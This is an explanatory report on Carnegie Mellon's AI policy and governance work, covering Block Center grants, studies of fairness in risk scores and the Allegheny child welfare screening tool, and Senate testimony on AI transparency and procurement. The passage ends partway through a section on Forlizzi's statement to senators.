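# Carnegie Mellon's work on AI policy and governance: the Block Center, Heinz College and federal engagement

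## How Carnegie Mellon's AI policy work is organised and paid for

Carnegie Mellon University is a private research university in Pittsburgh, Pennsylvania, best known for computer science and robotics. Its researchers also try to influence how governments buy, use and regulate artificial intelligence by publishing studies, teaching officials, testifying before Congress and running federally funded research centres. No single office directs this work. Most of the people involved belong to either the public policy school or the computer science school, and a fairly small centre, the Block Center for Technology and Society, gives grants to members of both.

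The Heinz College of Information Systems and Public Policy, the university's policy school, trains people for careers in government and in managing technology. Its faculty includes economists who study how technology affects markets and jobs. Researchers in the School of Computer Science build and test AI systems, and members of the school's Human-Computer Interaction Institute study how people work with software. Very roughly, Heinz College provides the policy analysis and the institutional home, and the computer scientists provide much of the technical research, but the roles overlap. Jodi Forlizzi, a computer scientist, has briefed US senators on AI in the workforce, and the economist who now directs the Block Center holds a courtesy post in the Machine Learning Department.

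The National Science Foundation and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) each fund a research centre at Carnegie Mellon. The National Science Foundation, which pays for university research mostly through competitive grants, funds the AI Institute for Societal Decision Making (AI-SDM). NIST, the part of the Commerce Department that develops measurements and voluntary standards, funds the AI Measurement Science and Engineering center (AIMSEC). In 2023 NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance on finding, measuring and managing the risks of an AI system.

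### The gift and the people in charge

In February 2018 Keith Block and his wife, Suzanne Kelley, gave $15 million to establish the Block Center inside Heinz College, where Block had earned a master's degree. Block was then president and chief operating officer of the software company Salesforce, so the centre's main donor came from the industry it would study. He had also been a trustee of the university since 2014 and sat on the Heinz dean's advisory board, according to a letter to the university from Jahanian (2018), then its interim president.

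Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Launches Block Center to Examine Societal Impact of Emerging Technologies* (2018) promised a centre that would employ researchers to write policy recommendations, starting with the future of work. The centre gives its founding year as 2019. It has since added AI as a main subject through Responsible AI, a university-wide initiative that the School of Computer Science supports.

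The Block Center's own staff has stayed small. Its *Our People* page lists six people: the director, two postdoctoral researchers, two administrators and a master's student on a fellowship. It also lists 115 affiliated experts at Carnegie Mellon and partner universities. Three of the centre's six advisers hold posts in computer science, two are from Heinz College and one is an ethicist. The centre therefore mostly funds and promotes the work of people employed elsewhere in the university, which makes it hard to separate its own output from theirs.

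Ramayya Krishnan, a professor of management science and information systems, was the centre's founding faculty director and also served as dean of Heinz College for more than 16 years. Carnegie Mellon announced that he would stop leading the centre in July 2025 but continue to work with AIMSEC and on many of the centre's initiatives. Kirsten Martin, a technology ethics specialist from the University of Notre Dame, became dean on 1 July 2025 and took over the centre as interim faculty director.

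The permanent successor is Michael Luca, an economist at Heinz College who studies the design of online information environments. The university has not given a clear starting date for the appointment, but Crow (2026), in *Tech policy is at a crossroads, and CMU's new Block Center director*, reported it as new on 28 September 2026. Luca told Crow that society needs a clearer view of what a policy does once it is in force, and he hopes the centre can provide one. His appointment also separates the jobs of running the college and running the centre, which Krishnan and then Martin had held together.

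### How a grant works

The Block Center says it funds research, connects the researchers with public, private and non-profit partners, and then deploys the findings. It invites funding proposals each year. Under the 2024–2025 *Call for Proposals*, faculty from any department could request up to $80,000 for a 12-month project, and doctoral students could apply alongside a faculty member. The money could pay for students and postdoctoral researchers, data, travel and meetings, but not faculty salaries.

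In three or four pages, applicants had to state a scientific question, explain why it mattered for policy, say whether a policy organisation might want the findings, and estimate the chance of winning further funding. The centre's faculty leadership and staff chose among the proposals. The published procedure gives no role to donors or outside reviewers. Winning teams had to send the centre a brief update after six months and a final report.

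The centre chose projects for their scientific rigour, fit with its research priorities, quality of team, feasibility, and likelihood of attracting additional funding. It gave priority to interdisciplinary teams and to those with junior faculty. Adoption by a government was not a criterion, so a project could meet the criteria by producing a good paper and a larger grant, even if no official read the paper. This seems a reasonable way to run a fund for early-stage research, but it makes the number of grants poor evidence of policy influence.

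The seed fund is modest, at $2.4 million for 2019 to 2024 according to the centre's impact report, or somewhat under half a million dollars a year. Awards averaged about $50,000 per project, which might support a student and some data collection, and 88 faculty members took part. The report's graphic and text differ slightly on the number of projects, but dividing the total by the average award gives 48.

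The Block Center's seed grants fund varied projects. Its *Block Seed Fund Awards* page describes a web tool to help struggling communities map their assets and compete for public funds, an experiment with a staffing platform that randomly added bonus wages to unfilled jobs, and a study of how municipalities buy AI from vendors, intended to produce templates and checklists for them. Several grants took up NIST's framework. Rayid Ghani's team proposed to match the framework's general categories to the steps of scoping, building and validating a model for a public agency, and to write software toolkits for this purpose. Norman Sadeh proposed to adapt methods that engineers already use to anticipate threats to privacy.

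Besides the grants, the centre arranges research talks, academic conferences and events in Washington, including the Block Center's *Tech Policy Forum* (2026) on recommendation algorithms. It also offers an "AI 101" course to union members, journalists and government representatives.

### One grant followed to its result

A seed grant funded ParticipAI, a project led by the computer scientist Maarten Sap. His proposal concerned AI uses that both help and harm people, such as a therapy app that might prevent self-harm in one user and cause it in another. He argued that decisions about such uses need input from the general public as well as technologists and lawmakers.

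To gather that input, Mun, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Particip-AI*, built a survey and recruited 300 US adults through Prolific, an online platform for paid research participants. They aimed for ten equal groups, one for each combination of five ethnic categories and two age bands, and balanced each group by sex. They received responses from 295 people, who took a median of 25 minutes.

The survey first described two imaginary technologies. "Tech-X" resembled the chatbots of the time. "Tech-X 10" was a version from five to ten years later, with expert knowledge or better and connections to other devices. Participants said whether each should exist and wrote down tasks that it could do. Each participant then picked one of their own tasks, the one they thought AI would change most drastically, and answered the remaining questions about that task only:

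- What good would it do if AI took on the task, and what harm could come from misuse or from the system working badly?
- What would people lose, and what would they gain, if nobody ever developed this application?
- All things considered, should developers build it?

About 86% said that Tech-X should exist, and 85% said the same of Tech-X 10. On the final question, 83% wanted their chosen application developed. People were judging an idea they had come up with themselves, so the 83% does not measure public support for AI applications in general, let alone for any that a government might be considering.

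Of the tasks that people listed for Tech-X, 46% concerned personal life and only 5% concerned work, which Mun and colleagues contrast with the AI industry's focus on business. Applications at work also drew the most opposition, with 28% of those who had chosen one saying that developers should not build it. When participants imagined misuse, they most often mentioned social and psychological harms such as manipulation and misinformation (35% of answers). They most often associated system failure with economic harm (34%), followed by physical harm (30%).

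Mun and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to see which ratings predicted a "yes" on the final question. The strongest predictor was how bad it would be to go without the application (standardised coefficient 0.27), followed by the benefit of doing without it (−0.20) and the benefit of having it (0.16). Ratings of the harm from misuse or failure had no statistically significant link to the answer. If this holds up, a consultation that asks people only about the risks of a proposed system will miss much of what decides their view. However, 55% of the people who rejected their own chosen application also rejected Tech-X altogether, compared with 14% of all participants, so some answers probably reflect a general attitude to AI rather than a judgement of the particular application.

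The study has other limits. Its participants were English speakers in the United States who were comfortable enough with technology to take paid surveys online. Researchers hand-coded about a quarter of the written answers and used the language model GPT-4 to code the rest. Agreement between the model and the human coders was moderate to substantial, and somewhat better on the short answers about which groups would be affected.

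The Block Center deserves only part of the credit. The acknowledgements also name DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and the University of Washington's Tech Policy Lab, which is supported by foundations and Microsoft. Several of the researchers worked at that university or at the Allen Institute for AI. The grant produced a survey method, a public set of responses and a list of harms that complements the experts' lists. Mun and colleagues recommend the approach for governing AI but do not report any public body using it.

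### Partners outside Washington

The university's researchers had a partner in the hotel industry with a direct stake in their findings. Many hotels now use software to tell housekeepers which room to clean next. Elsa Roldan, then a 64-year-old housekeeper on the Las Vegas Strip, told reporters for Proof News' *More Stress, Fewer Breaks* that she had once had almost complete control over the order of her rooms, which she ticked off on a clipboard. She said an app now directed her from one room to the next "like if you were a robot".

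Forlizzi and colleagues studied this kind of system with UNITE HERE, which represents hotel workers and is the country's largest hospitality union. The National Science Foundation funded a major part of the research. Forlizzi (2022) wrote in *Preparing hospitality workers and workplaces for the future of automation* that the project was meant to give workers a voice on automation in an industry where it largely affects women and people on low incomes. The project was also meant to produce suggestions about job quality, training and career progression.

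Martinez-Lopez, Stringam and colleagues examined the hotel industry's labour shortage and questioned the common view that machines will simply fill the gap. They interviewed unionised room attendants about a widely used room-assignment system and developed the attendants' ideas for making it more transparent, giving them more control and taking better account of their workload. Stringam, Riordan and colleagues later conducted interviews at a unionised, mid-sized hotel on the West Coast. Ben Begleiter of the union UNITE HERE co-wrote both papers. The union's involvement presumably made it easier to reach workers and ask them the right questions, but it also links the research to one side in labour negotiations. Interviews in unionised hotels may also not represent the rest of the industry. A $75,000 grant from the Russell Sage Foundation should help address this, since it pays for a national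 survey as well as more interviews.

The Block Center contributed a seed grant to continue this work and turn it into policy. Forlizzi, Sarah Fox and Chinmay Kulkarni were to draft rules on automation and worker health in hospitality with the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the federal agency for workplace safety. The centre's list of awards describes this plan but mentions no resulting rule. The research clearly went ahead, but evidence that it led to regulation is missing.

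The Block Center's work with the state of Pennsylvania began with a request from government. On 20 September 2023 Governor Josh Shapiro visited Carnegie Mellon to sign an executive order on the state's own use of generative AI. The order set up a governing board to guide state agencies, and the Block Center supported the board's work. Advising the board was a more direct route into policy than a seed grant, because the board had decisions to make and a reason to want advice. Its effect is also harder to assess from outside. The Block Center's *Responsible AI* page says the initiative "significantly influences policy", but does not identify a state rule, purchase or training requirement that changed because of the university's advice.

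### What the centre funds now

Nearly all of the six projects for 2026–2027 are about AI and what happens when people rely on it. At the earlier average of $50,000 each, they would cost around $300,000 in total. The largest experiment in the Block Center's *Block Announces 2026-2027 Seed Fund Projects and Fellows* concerns sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell users what they already believe. John Conlon and Peter Schwardmann plan to test how AI advice affects about 1,500 participants' decisions about investing, shopping, fairness and public policy. In a related project, Tae Wan Kim and Taya Cohen will study whether managers make more ethical choices when an AI system gives them a moral verdict, prompts them to reflect, or backs the preference they started with.

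Sap, of ParticipAI, is now working with Motahhare Eslami on AI "delegates" that communicate and act on a person's behalf. Another team is looking for ways to measure how much a person and an AI each contributed to a piece of work, which matters for academic integrity and copyright. Holly Wiberg and Peter Zhang are building a planning tool for rural health systems that want to treat more patients at home.

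The project closest to lawmaking is about data centres and the energy systems that supply them. Sarah Fox, Costa Samaras and Emma Strubell will work with residents, officials, unions and technical experts across Pennsylvania on how communities can influence what companies build near them. They plan a toolkit with model ordinances, standards for what a developer should give the community in return, and ways to hold developers to their commitments. A town council could adopt a model ordinance almost word for word, so the project's influence would be unusually easy to check by comparing the two texts.

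## Research on fairness and accountability in public-sector algorithms

Carnegie Mellon researchers were studying government algorithms before the Block Center existed. In 2017, Alexandra Chouldechova, then at Heinz College, proved that a risk score usually cannot meet several common standards of fairness at once. She and others at the university later studied a child welfare tool used in Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, but the evidence on that tool is harder to interpret.

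### Why a score cannot be fair in every way

Chouldechova was responding to a dispute about software used in criminal courts. *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica, examined COMPAS, which scores how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. It found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated high-risk. The software's developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating meant the same thing for both groups, because about the same share of Black and white defendants with that rating went on to reoffend.

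Both claims were correct. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, explained how they fit together with one equation, which holds for any group of people and any cut-off score:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

- p is the base rate, the share of the group who reoffend.
- PPV is the positive predictive value: among people whom the model flags as high-risk, the share who reoffend.
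- FNR is the false negative rate: among people who reoffend, the share whom the model fails to flag.
- FPR is the false positive rate: among people who do not reoffend, the share whom the model flags.

The equation comes from counting people. In a group of n people, pn reoffend, and the model correctly flags (1 − FNR) × pn of them. It wrongly flags (1 − PPV) / PPV people for each correct flag. Dividing the number of wrong flags by the (1 − p)n people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate.

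In a hypothetical example, a model has a positive predictive value of 0.6 and a false negative rate of 0.4 in each of two groups of 1,000 people. The groups differ only in their base rates.

| | Group A (base rate 0.5) | Group B (base rate 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Correct flags | 300 | 180 |
| All flags | 500 | 300 |
| Wrong flags | 200 | 120 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
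| False positive rate | 40% | about 17% |

A flag is equally reliable in both groups, and the model flags the same share of reoffenders in each. Yet a person who will not reoffend is more than twice as likely to be flagged in Group A as in Group B.

Unless the software makes almost no mistakes, a designer can close that gap only by creating another. If the designer cut Group A's false positive rate to 17% and kept its PPV at 0.6, the software would miss 74% of reoffenders in Group A, compared with 40% in Group B. If the designer instead set the false positive and false negative rates at 40% in both groups, only 39% of the people flagged in Group B would reoffend, compared with 60% in Group A.

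In the data ProPublica released on 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years. Even if positive predictive values and false negative rates were equal for both groups, that difference would make the false positive rate for Black defendants about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants. Chouldechova noted that two other teams had reached closely related results at about the same time, so the discovery was not Carnegie Mellon's alone.

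The equation does not determine which kind of equality a government should give up. The choice depends partly on what happens to people who are flagged. Suppose a court adds a year to the sentence of everyone rated high-risk. In the example above, people in Group A who would not have reoffended would serve 2.7 months more on average than their counterparts in Group B. If people who were flagged got a place on a helpful programme instead, the same imbalance would matter much less, and missing people who need help would matter more. Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". The equation also uses the recorded base rate without correcting for bias in the records. If police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, a government that equalises any of these rates is relying on a distorted record.

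### Whether fairness costs accuracy

In *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020) found that making models fairer had a negligible effect on their accuracy in real policy problems in education, mental health, criminal justice and housing safety. Rayid Ghani holds a joint post in Heinz College and the Machine Learning Department and has testified to the Senate.

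In these problems, an agency can help only a limited number of people and uses a model to choose them. The researchers adjusted the cut-off score for each group, without changing the trained model, so that the programme would reach a similar share of the people in need in every group without growing. They measured accuracy by how many of the people selected needed help. Fairness improved substantially, with a negligible loss of accuracy.

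This does not contradict Chouldechova, because Rodolfa and colleagues equalised the share of people in need whom a programme reaches (1 − FNR) and let other rates differ. The two groups in the table above are already equal by that standard. The finding is encouraging for agencies that distribute scarce help, but it comes from particular datasets and may not apply to punishment. A US agency that openly used different cut-offs by race might also face a legal challenge. Rodolfa and colleagues caution that fairness depends on how people use a model's predictions as well as on the predictions themselves.

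### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

Allegheny County, which contains Pittsburgh, gave researchers an unusual chance to watch people use predictions. Since August 2016, its Department of Human Services (DHS) has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help staff handle reports of possible child abuse or neglect. Researchers outside Carnegie Mellon built it. According to Allegheny County DHS's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, the county ran a competition and gave the contract to a team led by Rhema Vaithianathan of Auckland University of Technology, which included Emily Putnam-Hornstein, then at the University of Southern California.

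Pennsylvania law requires an investigation whenever a report alleges abuse as the state defines it. For other reports, mostly of neglect, the county can choose whether to investigate. A call screener gathers information, makes a recommendation and runs the tool. A supervisor then makes the final decision.

The first version contained two models. One estimated the chance that someone would report the child again within two years if the county did not investigate. The other estimated the chance that the child would be taken into foster care within two years if it investigated. Each model gave every child in the report a score from 1 to 20, and staff saw only the highest score. A foster care score of 18 or more triggered a "mandatory" investigation, which a supervisor could override.

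### What screeners did with wrong scores

During the tool's first year and a half, a fault in the county's database queries turned some inputs into zeros, so some families received wrong scores, though usually not by much. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used the error to test whether staff followed the tool blindly, an experiment that would have been unethical to run on purpose. Maria De-Arteaga and Chouldechova were affiliated with Heinz, and Riccardo Fogliato was in the statistics department.

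The study covered 11,802 referrals (reports to the hotline) from January 2015 to December 2017 in which staff could choose whether to investigate. The share they investigated stayed at about 45% after the tool arrived, probably because the county was already investigating as many families as it could, but the choice of families changed. Before the tool existed, staff investigated 58% of the cases that would have counted as mandatory under it, and afterwards they investigated 71% of such cases.

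The researchers then recalculated what each score should have been. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff investigated nearly 60% of those whose true score was higher, but around 30% of the others. They investigated 57% of the cases that the screen wrongly labelled mandatory, compared with 66% of all cases with that label. Staff could still see the underlying records and had heard the call, which presumably helped them notice that something was wrong.

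They were much better at catching scores that were too low than scores that were too high. They showed no clear pattern of correcting overestimated scores except at the very top of the scale, so human review did less to protect families from needless investigation than to protect children from being overlooked. Treating the corrected score as the truth is also somewhat circular, which the researchers partly addressed by looking at what investigators found. In the same 11-to-15 band, more than half of the investigated families with underestimated scores received services, compared with 15% of the rest.

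All of these screeners had learned the job without the tool, and De-Arteaga and colleagues wondered whether later recruits would be as independent. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) gives some reason for concern, because it found that less experienced workers' decisions followed the scores more closely than those of colleagues who had worked there before 2016. This does not show that the less experienced workers were also more likely to follow wrong scores.

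### Whether the tool widened the racial gap

In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) examined what would have happened if the county had relied on the tool's scores alone. They compared staff decisions between August 2016 and May 2018 with a hypothetical policy of investigating every child with a score of 15 or more, which the tool's display labelled high-risk. Most of the team were at Carnegie Mellon, but the paper lists no Heinz affiliation.

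Under the hypothetical policy, the county would have investigated 71% of Black children and 51% of white children, a gap of 20 percentage points. Staff using the tool investigated 61.8% and 52.8%, a gap of 9 points. The size of the difference depends partly on the policy's cut-off of 15, which produced the second-largest gap of any cut-off from 10 to 20. Cheng and colleagues chose 15 because it matched the tool's own labels and would have led to about as many investigations as actually took place. Staff decisions had a smaller racial gap than the policy at every cut-off they tested.

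To find out why, the team observed and interviewed nine call screeners and four supervisors in 2021. Staff looked at the whole situation and discounted some of the history that raised scores. In a 2022 post for the research lab GroupLens, Logan Stapleton described a worker who thought a prison term from ten years earlier was irrelevant.

In April 2022 county employees told the team that some of the data files were unsuitable and sent new ones. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) reran the full analysis within days and reported the results in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*. The main result held, with a racial gap of 17.9 points for the tool alone and 7.1 for staff using it. In the original data the tool alone had been correct for 51.0% of children and staff for 46.5%, but in the new data the figures were 48.4% and 50.4%,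 so the team withdrew any claim about which was more accurate. Checking decisions against later events is hard in any case, because a decision to investigate also changes what happens to a child afterwards.

Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, instead compared staff decisions made with the tool to those made without it. They examined 79,725 referrals from January 2010 to September 2019 and measured how much the racial gap in investigations changed after the tool was introduced in August 2016. Before then, referrals involving a Black child were 10.9 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation. The tool reduced that gap by 3.3 points, or 31%. Among referrals with similar characteristics and risk scores, the gap fell by 3.1 points from 6.4.

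| Black–white gap in investigations, in percentage points | Staff before the tool | Tool alone (hypothetical) | Staff with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, original data | 11.3 | 20 | 9 |
| Stapleton and colleagues, corrected data | 7.8 | 17.9 | 7.1 |
| Rittenhouse and colleagues | 10.9 | not estimated | 7.6 |

The results conflict much less than the argument about them suggests. All three analyses find the smallest gap when staff work with the tool. Rittenhouse and colleagues object that Cheng's comparison is "purely theoretical", since the county never meant the tool to act alone. That objection is fair when judging whether the county should have adopted the tool, but Cheng's comparison is the right one for a government considering removing the staff to save money.

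Estimates of the size of the benefit differ. In the corrected Carnegie Mellon data, the gap narrowed only slightly after the tool was introduced, from 7.8 points to 7.1. That is a simple before-and-after difference over about three years, counted by child. Rittenhouse and colleagues counted by referral, used nearly ten years of data and, in some of their estimates, adjusted for the kinds of allegation and the people making them. Their estimate is probably the better guide to the tool's effect, but it assumes that the gap would otherwise have stayed on the same course. In their yearly figures, the overall gap fell sharply at first and then rebounded, though the improvement lasted among the highest-risk referrals.

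The studies also suggest different lessons for design. Rittenhouse and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to the rule that high-scoring cases are investigated by default, which cut the gap in the highest-risk band by 6 points, or 65%. The Carnegie Mellon teams emphasise the freedom to overrule the tool. Both explanations can be right. Before 2016, staff were less likely to investigate a high-risk white family than an equally high-risk Black one, and the default corrected some of that. But the tool gave high scores to 67.9% of Black children and only 50.0% of white children, so enforcing every high score would widen the gap again. On this evidence, a strong default that a supervisor can overturn seems a sensible compromise.

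A smaller gap would not help if the county were investigating the wrong families, so Rittenhouse and colleagues looked at cases that staff had declined to investigate but in which a child entered foster care within six months. As a share of all referrals, such cases fell from 1.50% to 1.17% for white families and from 3.02% to 2.70% for Black families. Investigations that did not lead to foster care also became less common overall, though they rose in the highest-risk band. The racial gap in removals from home within three months roughly halved, but that estimate barely meets a weak standard of statistical significance.

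Because Vaithianathan and Putnam-Hornstein built the tool under contract and still work with the county, as their paper discloses, there is reason to want replication. The closest thing to a replication is a field experiment at an agency elsewhere. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) found that giving child protection workers there access to a risk score narrowed the racial gap in investigations of low-risk children. However, Black children made up only about 4% of the children involved with that agency, and its workers saw a score without Allegheny's default rule.

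### Where the tool stands now

The county says it still uses the tool and has advised other jurisdictions on building their own. The current model differs from the one that most of this research examined. According to Allegheny County DHS (2024), it estimates the chance that a judge will order a child's removal from home within two years. The Carnegie Mellon studies cover the first version, and Rittenhouse and colleagues had only three months of decisions made with the third, so none of these gaps is a measurement of the tool in 2026.

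Newer evidence also raises doubts about how much such scores change decisions. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores, ignored those in the middle, and seldom changed a decision to match a score. They thought the tool gave too much weight to the past and used too little information about the present, but they did not object to it in principle.

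Besides the racial gap, critics raise objections that comparing investigation rates cannot resolve. According to the MacArthur Foundation's summary of their analysis, the American Civil Liberties Union and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group argued that the tool's design choices were really policy choices. They criticised its use of behavioural health records, which can reveal a disability, and the lack of any way for families to correct old data.

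An Associated Press story carried by Medical Xpress (2022) reported the Carnegie Mellon team's findings that the tool had flagged a disproportionate number of Black children for mandatory investigation and that staff disagreed with about a third of its scores. In the corrected data, 32.5% of Black children and 20.8% of white children had the mandatory label. By January 2023 the Justice Department was examining the tool for possible discrimination against families with disabilities, according to another Associated Press report in Fortune (2023). ABA Journal's *Does artificial intelligence discriminate in child neglect case assessments?* lists the Carnegie Mellon research, civil liberties reports and the press coverage among the things that prompted the department's interest.

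This is better evidence of influence than a university's own account, but the credit is shared, and the federal scrutiny did not amount to a change in policy, as the county kept the tool. Rittenhouse and colleagues note that Oregon, whose screening tool was inspired by Allegheny's, halted an algorithm after concerns about its effect on Black families, but they do not link that decision to the Carnegie Mellon findings.

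Chouldechova has since moved to Microsoft Research, where she contributed to *Position*, a paper on evaluating generative AI by Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025).

### How cities buy AI

Allegheny County is an unusually open research subject. It published its contract competition, paid for outside evaluations, admitted the scoring fault and gave data to researchers who might criticise it. Most local governments buy their systems ready-made and so know far less about them.

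For *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2024), Johnson, Heidari and colleagues interviewed employees of seven US cities about AI purchases. All seven cities were already using AI from vendors, and five could not develop their own. They used it for purposes such as communicating with residents, helping the police and supporting administrative decisions.

City employees repeatedly told the researchers that AI had to go through the existing purchasing process, a mix of laws, guidelines and office habits that predates AI purchases. That process largely determines who in the city has a say in a purchase and what criteria they use. Some of the cities had begun to adapt it. The Block Center's seed grant for procurement templates and checklists, described earlier, addresses the same problem.

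Purchasing is also where Chouldechova's equation could be most useful in practice. To check a vendor's claim that its product is fair, a city needs the base rate, the positive predictive value and at least one of the error rates for each group. The city has much more power to demand those figures before it signs the contract.

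## Testimony and advice to Congress and federal agencies

A congressional committee may invite a professor to testify at a public hearing, which involves a written statement, questions from senators and often written follow-up questions. Senators also hold private briefings, and some academics sit on advisory committees. Universities send memos to incoming administrations or hold public events that officials may attend. Carnegie Mellon has used all of these routes to reach federal policymakers, though none obliges anyone in government to act.

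Hearings leave a much better record of the advice Congress receives than private meetings do, because they produce transcripts. In autumn 2023 senators also held nine "AI Insight Forums" with more than 150 experts, whose written statements are public but whose discussions were private. At a hearing the day after the first forum, Senator Richard Blumenthal argued that the public had a right to know what the participants had told senators (Senate Homeland Security Committee, *Governing AI Through Acquisition and Procurement*, 2024).

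Krishnan, then dean of Heinz College, sat on the National AI Advisory Committee (NAIAC), a group of 25 academics and company executives, according to the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette. In *AI's Procurement Challenge* (2023), the committee recommended that every federal agency make buying AI a priority and include it in planning for a presidential transition. Krishnan may have helped to shape that recommendation, but it came from the whole committee, and such advice is hard to trace to any one member.

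### Krishnan on transparency

In *The Need for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, Krishnan (2023) told a Senate Commerce subcommittee on 12 September 2023 that the leading AI companies would not disclose what data they had used to train their models or how they had tried to prevent harmful answers. He considered this unacceptable where AI helps to make serious decisions, as in health care, hiring and criminal justice. He also worried about deepfakes because there was no standard way to label AI-generated content.

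Krishnan wanted Congress to require federal agencies to use NIST's AI Risk Management Framework whenever they design, buy or use AI. He also wanted it to require companies to mark the output of every generative model and supply a tool that reads the mark. He pointed out that developers needed the marks too, because they train new models on text and images from the internet, which contains more and more AI output. He acknowledged that marking text was still difficult and that people would try to defeat any method.

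Developers would also have to document where their training data came from, what rights they had to it and how they had checked it for bias. Krishnan compared this document to a nutrition label. An outside auditor would verify it. For high-stakes uses, an auditor would also test the whole system against NIST standards before deployment.

Since testing will not catch everything, Krishnan's last request was for a federal rapid response team that would record AI failures, test models, and tell vendors and users how to fix problems. He based the idea on the computer emergency response team that the government set up in the late 1980s to deal with security flaws. He wanted Congress to create the new team quickly through existing federally funded research centres. Carnegie Mellon runs one of those, the Software Engineering Institute, which has housed the original team since 1988, so the university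 could have gained from its dean's proposal.

The Senate Commerce Committee's hearing record, *The Need for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), contains several objections to such ideas. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that if every product that uses AI had to carry a notice, even search engines and spellcheckers would have one, and people would soon stop noticing it. Krishnan's plan was narrower because it covered only models that produce content, but the objection has probably grown stronger as companies have added generative features to ordinary software.

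Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank, argued that more explainable AI systems are often less accurate. This is a weak objection to Krishnan's request for records of data and test results, which do not require a simpler model. Omaar also preferred metadata that records the origin of any content, human or artificial, to a rule that AI systems must disclose themselves. Krishnan also favored such metadata, and the two disagreed mainly about whether the government should support or require it.

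Senator Ted Cruz asked how often the best existing tools mistake authentic images for AI-generated ones. Krishnan's written reply did not include an error rate. He explained that his proposal relied on tools that read a label and on a code of conduct that a federal agency could enforce, and he listed four papers on detecting fakes without labels.

A tool that checks for a deliberate mark should rarely flag a real photograph, while one that relies on appearance sometimes will. However, Krishnan told Senator Brian Schatz that some open-source models would never comply with labeling, so a missing label would not show that an image was real.

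Two of his other written answers went beyond the prepared statement. One discussed red-teaming, the practice of trying to make a system fail or cause harm. He said that people too often reduce it to tricking a chatbot with clever prompts, and he wanted it to cover unreliable performance, deliberate attacks such as corrupted training data, and the effects of the whole system, including the people who use it. Asked whether one agency should regulate AI, he proposed giving existing regulators more expertise and money to oversee AI in their own fields, and creating a new commission to coordinate standards with other countries.

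### Ghani on how agencies buy AI

Two days later, Ghani (2023) told the Senate Homeland Security committee in *Governing AI Through Acquisition and Procurement* that agencies too often shop for "AI" before they know what problem they want to solve. The committee's chairman, Gary Peters, said federal agencies had bought more than half of their AI tools from commercial vendors. A bad purchase can therefore cause much of the harm that people later blame on an algorithm.

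Ghani mainly argued that using AI requires a government to state its values. If a lender uses a model to predict who will repay, for example, someone must decide how much worse it is to refuse a good borrower than to lend to a bad one, and whether the answer differs between groups of people. Loan officers routinely make such choices without writing them down, but a developer has to build them into the system, so the vendor will make them if the buyer does not.

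He recommended buying AI for specific uses and involving affected people from the start. He also recommended that agencies share standard contract templates, which he admitted seems to contradict buying for specific uses. He answered that goals and measures of success depend on the use, but the evidence an agency should demand is much the same for all uses. A vendor would have to show what the system was designed to optimise, whom it fails, how its performance changed during a trial, and how people could challenge a decision. The agency would also compare the system with the human decisions it was meant to improve.

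Another witness, CrowdAI co-founder Devaki Raj, gave an example of why this matters. She described a model that searched aerial images for remote airstrips used by drug traffickers. It found every airstrip, but it also flagged so many dirt roads that it burdened the analysts. In the terms of the previous section, its false negative rate was zero and its positive predictive value was poor. A buyer who asked only how many airstrips it found would not have learned about the false alarms.

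Ghani's fourth recommendation was to give procurement staff training and tools. They would learn to avoid long contracts they could not leave, hidden costs, and systems that would not let them export their own data. They would also set dates on which a system expires unless the agency renews it. He suggested that agencies could at first get help from universities, which again would have created work for institutions like his own.

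Senator James Lankford complained that everyone wanted "responsible" AI but nobody could define it. Raj suggested that everyone should benefit equally, and the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li replied that the definition depended on the use. Ghani's written statement contains a more practical answer, which is to define the term separately in each contract as a list of outcomes and acceptable errors. That leaves open who settles disagreements among the agency, the vendor and the public.

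William Roberts, a former head of acquisition at the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, said that after the government awards a contract, people concentrate on whether the product works and sometimes give less attention to plans for responsible use. Ghani's answer would be continuous monitoring, but an agency has to pay for that and keep doing it.

Senator Rand Paul raised a more fundamental objection. He doubted that contracts and transparency could protect the public when senators could not agree whether the government was already violating free speech by pressing social media companies to remove posts. Procurement rules can make a vendor serve an agency's goals, but they do little when the goals themselves are the problem. Ghani did argue that people need to be told when AI was involved in a decision and have a way to challenge it. He compared this with the explanation a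 US bank must give when it refuses a loan.

### Forlizzi on workers

In *Statement to the US Senate*, Forlizzi (2023) addressed the Insight Forum on innovation on 24 October 2023. Carnegie Mellon University's *Forlizzi Briefs Senators on AI in the Workforce* describes her statement as testimony, but the forum was not a hearing, and the senators held a separate forum on the workforce a week later.

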